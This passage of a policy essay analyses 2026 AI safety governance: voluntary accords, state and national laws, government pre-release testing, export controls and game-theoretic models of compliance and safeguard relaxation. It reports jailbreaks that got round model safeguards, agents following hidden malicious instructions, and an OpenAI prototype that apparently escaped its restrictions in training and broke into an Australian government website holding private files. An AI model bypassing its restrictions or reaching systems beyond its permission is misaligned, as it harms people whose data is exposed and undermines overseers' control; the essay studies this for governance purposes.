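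This comes closer to a race to the top than the spread of frameworks did, because one developer acted alone and its main rival followed within days without a government deadline. But neither promised to slow down alone, which would have been a much greater sacrifice. A company may therefore match a rival's promise to admit evaluators but not a promise to slow down.

Reputation may also have mattered for other reasons. According to the Los Angeles Times, some critics thought both chief executives wanted to please investors before their companies went public, and to prepare for elections in which voters might turn against AI. An Anthropic engineer had also just resigned and called for a pause. Because all this happened within a few weeks, the causes cannot be separated by timing, whereas the summit deadlines made that possible for the frameworks.

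Other developers followed less closely. When the Associated Press asked the signatories of the White House accord in October what they were doing about safety, Google pointed to its existing tests and its work on common norms. Meta mentioned updated standards for its most capable models and changes to how its board works. Nvidia and SpaceXAI did not reply.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The 308-word accord sets out four layers of control, according to Mondaq. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make chemical weapons, during both training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should then read both sets of reports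 and make sure the company fixes the problems.

Companies in other industries already use similar layers, and the signatories gave up little by accepting them. The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. It does not set qualifications for auditors, require companies to publish audit findings, or specify what a board committee must do about a serious problem. A signatory could hire an auditor, receive a report of serious problems, discuss it in committee and release the model on time without breaking any specific term.

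The companies are to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and convene the board committees by 31 January 2027. The White House used weaker language for the committees, saying only that the companies "will aim to" convene them on time. At the 3 December meeting that set these dates, the companies also agreed to form the internal team by the end of December, according to CNA. By the same deadline, they are to announce how they will keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

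Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, compared the accord unfavourably with the voluntary commitments developers made under President Biden, which included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Both spoke to the Associated Press.

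The nuclear utilities policed themselves under a regulator that could close their plants. The AI companies, by contrast, signed an accord with a president who praised their "self-policing" and had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. The accord does mention that the government may later want to write its steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report would be due on about 1 February 2027, a day after the deadline for the board committees. The accord would carry more of a threat if the report recommended binding rules for companies that had missed their deadlines, but nothing in Trump's statements suggests that it will.

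A voluntary promise can have some legal force. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC can act against a company that claims to follow a safety practice but doesn't. In September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. The threat of action for deception works only against clear promises, so it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

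### How law changes the choice

In the earlier example of a free test suite, a firm gained 2 by testing and ignoring a bad result, and lost 10 by acting on it. A law can make acting on the result the better choice if the average penalty for ignoring it exceeds 12. With an even chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 24. The firm also cannot avoid this penalty by refusing to join, as it could with a voluntary standard.

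A common practice can become a legal duty without legislation. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug companies did not supply radios then, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an American appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that skips a free and widely used safety test would have similar trouble defending itself after an accident. One that runs the test and acts on the result has evidence that it took care.

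The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this, and companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance in their own way. From August 2026 the European Commission could fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

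The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright chapter. Meta did not sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing makes sense for a company if the code saves it more than the code's extra requirements cost. Suppose proving compliance independently costs 6, while using the code costs 2 plus 3 for requirements that go beyond the Act. The company saves 1 by signing. If the extra requirements cost 7, it does better to refuse. xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter cost it less than the copyright chapter would have. The choice is weaker evidence of how much xAI does for safety, since it already had a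 draft framework and the law would bind it anyway.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes, so the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a release by several weeks. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry such a company more.

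SB 53 also lets each developer decide most of what its framework requires. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that scores above 30 percent on a dangerous task, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both release a model that scores 40 percent, only the first has clearly broken the law. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less. It must publish and justify important changes to its framework, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a promise.

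Other laws add outside checks. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. The Illinois audits will check whether developers comply, which raises the chance that outsiders catch a breach. Several bills in Congress would require audits, testing before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had passed by late November 2026.

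California has passed two more laws to create a supply of such checkers, according to Random Lengths News. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Early drafts of SB 813 would have given developers a legal defence if one of these organisations had certified their model. Such a defence rewards developers for passing an assessment, but it also protects careless developers if the assessment is too easy.

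On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published expert recommendations that California, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and use. A developer could then no longer reduce its duties by rewriting its safety framework. The state would need enough expertise to write good standards and revise them as models changed, and it might start from methods that leading developers had already published.

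The recommendations would also let California limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI, and order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. The shutdown power resembles the one the NRC used at Peach Bottom. It would work best on models that run on their developers' own servers.

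## Why governments accept or refuse tests that developers supply

A government that sets its own safety standards, as California's advisers recommend, has to get much of its knowledge from the companies it wants to oversee. Developers know where their models fail, have the computers to run large tests, and can start testing before anyone outside the company has seen the model. A government might take nine months to build its own test, and if developers release new models every three months, the test will be three models behind when it is ready.

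Accepting a developer's test carries other risks. Officials who never build tests may lose the ability to judge them, and then need the developer's help with the next test too. The public may stop trusting an agency that seems to repeat a company's verdict on itself. A company can also design a test, deliberately or not, around the dangers its own models handle well.

Suppose a developer's test misses 20 percent of dangerous flaws, and a government's own test, built with less money, misses 30 percent. If the two tests miss flaws independently, only 6 percent escape both. A government that reruns the developer's test instead of using its own can confirm that the developer reported its results honestly, but it will miss the same 20 percent.

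### Tools, access and policy

A government can use a developer's tools, test a model with the developer's permission, or write the developer's standard into policy, and it can do any of these without the others.

A government gives up the least independence when it uses a developer's tool. The UK AI Security Institute can read and change the code of Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, and can keep its copy if it has a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic also depends on the institute, because Petri runs on the institute's Inspect framework.

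When a government tests a model with the developer's permission, the developer decides which version the testers see, how long they have it and whether the safeguards are switched on. The developer can also end the arrangement.

A government that writes a developer's standard into policy will find it hard to undo. If the standard overlooks a danger, fixing it may take a new law. But a government can borrow a developer's idea and keep the authority for itself. California did this when it required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which developers had invented, and let the attorney general enforce them.

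### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main testing body for AI, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The UK institute, founded in November 2023, also relies on agreements with developers. It has described itself as a second check on developers' own work, not a regulator.

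In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined whether it could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In most cases the model gave answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The institutes published these results in November, about a month after Anthropic released the model, and neither had the power to delay the release.

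When the American institute announced its 2024 agreements, it said it would get access to the companies' models before and after release and would give the companies feedback. The announcement did not specify who could publish the results or what would happen if a company refused access.

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its models may hesitate to publish critical findings. Suppose a critical report is worth 5 to the public, and future access to the models is worth 20. Publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of losing access is below 25 percent. If the institute had a legal right of access, it could publish the report without worrying about losing it.

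A company that gives a government institute late access to a model can face political criticism. Google DeepMind told *Time* magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after releasing the model in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company said it was keeping the commitments, and the model stayed on sale.

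Governments can test an open model without the developer's permission because they can download it. In autumn 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests may well have been sound, but Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to doubt them, since CAISI is a foreign agency that reports to Lutnick, who promotes American products.

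### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to show the government their most powerful models before release. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The partners might then use the model for another month before the public gets it, so officials could have 60 days in all. They could also have far fewer than 30, because the order sets a maximum and no minimum. Some news reports, including Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), instead described a review of up to 30 days before public release.

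The order covers models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The government develops this benchmark itself but has chosen to rely on developers' permission for access to their models. The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence.

Under the White House's executive order on AI and cybersecurity, developers that take part can help the government choose the trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing these partners, and that it seems intended to use voluntary participation to achieve much the same result as compulsory approval.

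Outsiders can see little of this process. An official said in August that the administration had completed the framework for voluntary testing, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the cyber test. It also prevents other governments from copying the test or checking whether it works, so the United States would have to share at least part of it before it could become an international standard.

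OpenAI wanted more than the order provided. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published the same day, it asked for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, as well as independent audits and whistleblower protections. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons, since compulsory reviews would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

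In its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI had also asked the US government to promote American AI abroad. That July, Trump signed an order meant to get other countries to adopt American AI "standards, and governance models" (reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320*, 2025). If Congress made CAISI's tests compulsory at home, the government would have a standard to offer other countries, and OpenAI would already be used to meeting it.

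### What the June export ban meant for other countries

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The Commerce Department put both models under export controls on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the company had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and that it disabled both models for its customers, so Americans lost access too.

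Accounts differ on who found the problem behind the ban. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the safeguards. According to Gold, Amazon had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called such jailbreaks simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. If Gold's account is right, the US government acted on a test by Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and builds its own models.

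The government then let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again from 28 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July, 19 days after the ban. It had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for future models.

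Testing is still voluntary under the June order, but developers now know what the government can do under other laws. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the normal process. It had asked for compulsory tests that same month, so it was probably objecting to officials choosing customers case by case, which is harder for a company to prepare for than a published test.

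The ban showed other countries that a contract with an American supplier cannot guarantee access, since Anthropic could have had to cut off a foreign ministry even after promising it uninterrupted service. A foreign safety institute testing a model through Anthropic's servers could also lose access partway through. It would keep any software it had downloaded, and its country would keep any standard it had copied into law, so the risk falls mainly on governments that need continuing access to a model.

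Suppose a foreign health service saves 10 a year by using an American model, but would lose 100 if the US government cut off access without warning. A backup costs 3 a year and would reduce that loss by 80, so it is worth buying if the yearly chance of a ban is above 3.75 percent. Before June 2026, many officials might have put the chance at 1 percent. An official who now puts it at 5 percent should buy a backup, such as a domestic model or an open one that nobody can withdraw.

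### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed the declaration that followed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but six of the ten were based outside the United States, among them Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

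The declaration stayed open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Unlike the Canadian version, the Dutch version also includes verification among the areas that need immediate results.

Governments and developers agreed to build a common framework for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public collection of tests and results. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to make sure they could shut down any model under their control, even during training.

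Some of the promises leave developers a lot of discretion. Developers agree to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already limits what evaluators see can probably continue to do so. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", which could include a standard that developers wrote and a government recognised. If a government has neither established nor recognised a standard, developers have nothing to comply with there.

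Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement also had no timetable or penalties.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. BetaKit questioned how well the commitments could work without the two leading countries in AI. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, however, LaCasse reports that Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles in December. The nonprofit Ditchley Foundation drafted these ten principles for responsible development. A company may find broad principles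 easier to accept than promises about shutdowns and outside testing, but Google's reason is not public.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting, but stressed that countries might oversee models differently. As in the coordination game, governments can agree on common measurements without agreeing on when a developer must stop.

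### Australia's decision

Australia went further the next day, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for compulsory safety rules and a new regulator to enforce them. In June, a prototype OpenAI model had bypassed its restrictions during training and hacked into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It entered a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

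Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the six proposed duties. Companies that offer the most advanced models would have to:

- keep security controls in place during development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety frameworks
- follow the rules as the government updates them

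A parliamentary committee had recommended all six in a letter of 12 October.

Under these duties, an Australian evaluator could rely on the law to get access to a model, whereas the UK institute has to ask the developer. How much difference this makes depends on which companies the rules cover, how much evaluators may see, what counts as an incident and how large the penalties are. The government has not yet decided any of these. An evaluator with a legal right to test a finished model for one week might learn less than one to whom a developer voluntarily gives six months of access.

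Strict penalties might also make companies slower to report incidents. Suppose OpenAI had expected a fine of 10 for reporting the breach, and a fine of 30 if it kept quiet and the government found out. Keeping quiet would have meant a lower expected fine if the chance of discovery was below one in three. The committee recommended limits on how authorities can use information that a company volunteers, and the government has agreed to explore such protections. If these protections reduced the fine for reporting to 2, keeping quiet would mean a lower expected fine only if the chance of discovery was below one in fifteen.

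Albanese called Australia a first mover, although European duties for advanced models have applied since 2025. Leading companies already publish safety frameworks, and some admit outside evaluators. Australia's proposed duties draw heavily on these practices but would make them compulsory. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said independent assessment of the models was important, and after the Medicare breach he would have found it hard to tell voters to rely on OpenAI's own tests.

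### What Chinese frameworks share with Western ones

Chinese bodies have written several frameworks of their own. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

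The Chinese documents have much in common with Western safety frameworks. Both deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control, and the Shanghai framework also links tests to thresholds and thresholds to precautions. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made joint safety commitments that covered testing for dangerous behaviour and greater transparency.

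Shared content is weak evidence that one framework influenced another, because engineers who study similar models are likely to worry about similar dangers. Suppose an observer initially thinks a Chinese framework is equally likely to have followed Western ones or to have been written independently. The observer expects a section on biological weapons in 95 percent of frameworks that follow Western ones and in 80 percent of independent ones. Finding that section raises the probability of influence only from 50 percent to about 54 percent. An unusual numerical threshold would be much stronger evidence. If it appeared in 30 percent of frameworks that followed Western ones and 2 percent of independent ones, finding it would raise the probability from 50 percent to about 94 percent.

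The Seoul commitments also provide some direct evidence of contact. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed them in May 2024 alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The text resembled Anthropic's policy, but Zhipu accepted it through a summit that the British and South Korean governments organised. Western companies may have supplied some of the ideas without Chinese authorities deciding to follow them.

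China's binding rules also have different aims. Companies that offer chatbots to the public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Under a TC260 document from February 2024, a company should test its model on at least 500 questions it ought to refuse, many of them political, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent. A model that passes could still be capable of helping someone build a weapon. The Chinese government does not rely on developers to volunteer for testing, and no Western company supplied this test.

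### Leaders, markets and rivals

Governments have often adopted leading developers' methods, but they do not always follow those developers' lead. Australia plans to require published frameworks, and the Paris declaration builds on the Seoul commitments. The US government, however, did not make its tests compulsory when OpenAI asked it to, and it did not join a declaration that three of the largest US AI companies signed.

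Fear of a leading developer's models can influence governments more than the developer's safety work or recommendations do. Prairie Public reported that Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of Mythos Preview caused alarm in Washington. This helped persuade an administration that had opposed AI regulation to support some safety measures. Australia acted after an OpenAI model entered its computers.

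Governments that expect a rival to release models quickly see longer testing as lost time, and rivalry with China helped to weaken the American order. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Trump was due to sign it in May but held back, saying he feared it would weaken American companies' lead over China. The final version allowed 30 days.

The size of a market also affects what a government can demand. Suppose a developer's sales in Australia are worth $10 million to it. If no other country had similar rules, following Australia's would cost $12 million, and the developer would leave. If European law already requires most of the same work, the extra cost might be only $2 million, and the developer would stay. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls Europe's influence on companies and governments elsewhere the Brussels effect. This effect could make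 rules like Australia's affordable for developers, but nothing the Australian government has announced shows that it chose its rules for this reason.

American influence is clearest where the United States controls something that other countries need. On 15 November it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Australia had announced its compulsory rules five days earlier, and Japan and Britain had just joined the Paris call. All three wanted to work closely with Washington on the technology needed to build AI, but they still made their own choices on safety. The declaration is therefore poor evidence that they would accept American safety tests.

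The evidence so far fits the view that developers supply much of the content of safety rules, while governments decide how binding to make them based on their voters, their rivals and the markets they depend on. But many of these decisions are only months old, and governments rarely explain which pressure mattered most.

Agreement will be harder to reach in the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that leaders will agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester that November. He will need the approval of both the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, and the American government resists international regulation. The two powers had already moved further apart at AI meetings by the summer of 2026, as the title of Brookings' *A summer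 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates. Even without them, other countries could agree to use the same tests, and Burnham has offered the UK institute's expertise. Those countries would then have comparable scores for American and Chinese models, but no say over whether developers released the models at home.

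## Why safety rules are harder to enforce than trade rules

Even if Britain persuaded the G20 to adopt common safety tests, a government might let a domestic developer release a model that had failed one. The other governments would then need a way to make breaking the agreement leave that government worse off than keeping it. Countries that trade with each other can do this by raising tariffs on only the offender's goods.

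### How WTO members punish a violation

The World Trade Organization (WTO) cannot fine a member that breaks a trade rule. If the member refuses to stop, the injured member can withdraw trade benefits it had granted, usually by raising tariffs. WTO dispute rules make this the last resort and allow it "on a discriminatory basis vis-à-vis the other Member". In a dispute with the United States, for example, Brazil could raise tariffs on American goods without raising them on Japanese goods.

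According to the economist Anderson, a government that loses a trade case gets a reasonable period in which to comply. If it doesn't, the two sides have 20 days to agree on compensation, and then the injured government can ask for permission to retaliate. The members grant permission unless all of them, including the injured government, agree to refuse it, so a refusal is unlikely. If the offender objects to the amount of retaliation, an arbitrator decides whether it is equivalent to the damage.

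In 1999 arbitrators let the United States retaliate against the European Union in two disputes. One was about European rules on banana imports, and the United States put 100 percent tariffs on European goods worth $191.4 million a year. The Union agreed to change its rules in 2001, and the tariffs ended. The other was about a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The retaliation covered $116.8 million of trade a year, and the Union kept the ban. A penalty that matches the victim's loss can be smaller than the offender's gain, so the offender may accept the penalty and keep breaking the rule.

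Scholars disagree about the purpose of WTO trade penalties. In *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, Spamann rejects the usual view that a penalty restores a balance between the two countries in a dispute. In *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO*, Grossman and Sykes ask what an "equivalent" penalty means in economic terms, and whether it should also reflect harm to third countries.

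The WTO system has practical weaknesses too. Tariffs raise prices in the country that imposes them, and Ecuador never used the right to retaliate that it won over bananas in 2000. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost the judges it needed to hear new cases, because the United States had blocked appointments. A government that loses a case can now delay the outcome by appealing to a body that cannot rule. Still, an injured country that is large enough can aim a penalty at the offender and limit the size of that penalty.

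### When the threat of retaliation is enough

The two developers in the costly-standard game chose only once, so each did better by skipping the test. If they choose again with every new model, A has to consider that B may stop testing once it sees A cheat.

Let T be the payoff from skipping the test while the rival runs it and acts on the result (4), R the payoff when both test (3), and P the payoff when neither does (2). Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one, so that a developer with δ = 0.9 values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now. B tests until A cheats and never tests again after that. A does at least as well by testing every time if

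R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of getting 3 in every round. The right side is the value of getting 4 once and 2 in every later round. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

If δ is 0.6, A gets 7.5 from testing every time and 7 from cheating, so A tests. If δ is 0.4, A gets 5 from testing every time and about 5.3 from cheating, so A cheats.

This assumes that B notices at once. If A's cheating stays hidden for k rounds, A collects 4 in each of them before its payoff falls to 2, and the condition becomes

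δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| Rounds before the rival notices (k) | Lowest δ at which A keeps testing |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.71 |
| **4** | 0.84 |
| **8** | 0.92 |

Governments that expect to trade with each other for decades can tolerate long delays before retaliation. A government that values next year's payoffs at 95 percent of this year's would keep to an agreement with these payoffs even if retaliation took 13 years to arrive. AI developers may care much less about later rounds, because they may expect the contest to end. If a developer sees a 20 percent chance in each round that some company will take a lead nobody can close, it values the next round's payoffs at no more than 80 percent of the current round's (δ is at most 0.8). Retaliation then deters it only if rivals discover the cheating within three rounds, which is nine months if developers release a model every three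 months.

Retaliation deters cheating better when cheating is exposed sooner. If an outside evaluator cut the time to detection, k, from eight periods to two, the minimum weight a developer must place on future payoffs for compliance to be worthwhile, δ, would fall from 0.92 to 0.71, even if the evaluator imposed no penalty.

### What changes when the rule is about safety

B threatened to stop testing. Carrying out the equivalent threat in trade mostly hurts the offender, but a careless AI release can hurt anyone. Suppose ten developers share a market, and each careless release does an expected 1 unit of harm to each of the other nine. If A gains 4 units from a careless release, four rivals would have to release carelessly too to cancel that gain. Their releases would do 36 units of expected harm to the ten developers, only 4 of which would fall on A, and would also harm the public.

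*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) quotes the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who observed that states rarely retaliate against a treaty violation by breaking the rules themselves, because they cannot target the response. Breaking the rules burdens members that have complied and may hurt the offender too little to change its behaviour.

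Safety violations are also harder to see. Exporters discover a new tariff when they have to pay it and then complain to their government, so they do much of the monitoring of trade rules. A developer that ran a test badly or ignored the result may be the only one that knows. An OpenAI model entered the Australian government's Medicare website in June 2026, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Some treaties use inspections to detect violations. The political scientist Dai notes that the organisation behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carries out both routine and special ones.

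Poor information causes false alarms as well as hidden breaches. If a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of looking careless to its rival in each round, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds is 64 percent. B's rule is never to test again after one breach, so cooperation would then probably collapse even though nobody had cheated. B could forgive a first offence, but A could then cheat once without being punished.

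Punishment also comes too late for some kinds of harm. *Not So Member-Driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) explains that WTO remedies aim to make the offender change its conduct and don't compensate for past injury. Although an exporter hurt by a tariff loses some sales, it can start selling again once the tariff is gone. But a developer that releases the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that let anyone run it, cannot recall the copies.

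The gain from cheating can be permanent too. Let w be the chance that one round of cheating puts A so far ahead that B's later response no longer matters, and A keeps getting 4. If B otherwise notices after one round, A now needs

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − w)(T − P)].

With w at 0.25, the lowest δ that deters A from cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If w is 0.5 or more, no threat of later punishment deters A, however patient it is. To prevent this kind of cheating, a rule has to stop the release beforehand, as a licence can.

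### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Several developers have nonetheless reserved the right to take less care if their competitors are careless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025 indicated that they considered how much risk a model added to what competitors' models already posed. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

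Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed the company to lower its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Under the broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower them if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

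OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 with more conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but can still lower its security levels if other public models with weaker security are about as capable.

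These clauses can work like B's threat in the repeated game, even if they are not meant to punish anyone. A developer that drops its safeguards to win customers knows that its rivals may do the same, which could reduce its payoff from 4 to 2. But the threat deters a developer only if it cares about losing its advantage over those rivals, and carrying out the threat exposes the public to a second developer without safeguards.

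The clauses also require information that developers rarely have. A developer must find out whether the rival's model has passed a threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would add much risk. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to tell whether even their own models have passed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without being sure the model needed them. Rivals may keep some safeguards secret, and a developer under competitive pressure may too readily conclude that its own are better.

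When a rival is careless, a developer that relaxes its own safeguards adds little risk only if three conditions hold. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon must already know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because the two models may have different strengths.

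Accidents are a clearer case, since the risk grows with the number of users. Suppose a careful developer has 60 million users and a careless one has 40 million, and that bad health advice seriously harms one user in a million each year with safeguards and five in a million without them. In total, 260 people are seriously harmed each year. If the careful developer also drops its safeguards, the total rises to 500.

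Small concessions can add up. If five developers each relax their safeguards once a year, and each change raises the total risk by 3 percent, the risk is 56 percent higher after three years, even though each change looked small. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster decline, in which one developer's defection leads many others to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow such a decline, but developers would still only have to be safer than the least careful one.

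### The change to Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic rewrote its policy again in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

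The 2024 clause applied only if a rival failed to take equivalent precautions, so a rival could keep it from applying by being careful. Under the 2026 condition, a rival close behind Anthropic can release it from the pledge, however careful the rival is. The newer rule therefore gives rivals less reason to be careful, and is less like retaliation than like an admission that a developer loses too much by pausing in a close race.

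Anthropic still delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks later in 2026, according to Amodei. But after the change it was free to decide on delays case by case, so a rival deciding whether to hold back its own model could no longer count on Anthropic to hold back too.

Developers argue that restraint by one company may achieve little. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it would add little risk by lowering its safeguards if a rival had already passed a threshold without adequate ones. OpenAI wrote that a rival's careless release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. Google DeepMind argued that some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

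Pausing can also give a rival the lead. If a careful developer is four months ahead and pauses for six, a careless rival ends up two months ahead. The rival may then win customers, attract the best engineers and have more say over the standards governments adopt. A developer worried about this can believe that continuing is safer than stopping, even though it would prefer that everyone stopped.

The argument is strongest for weakest-link dangers, where the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, and much weaker for harms to a developer's own users. It also assumes that the rival would not have slowed down too. If three developers each say they cannot pause because of the other two, all three may be telling the truth, and an agreement binding all three would leave each better off.

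### Why agreements with many members achieve less

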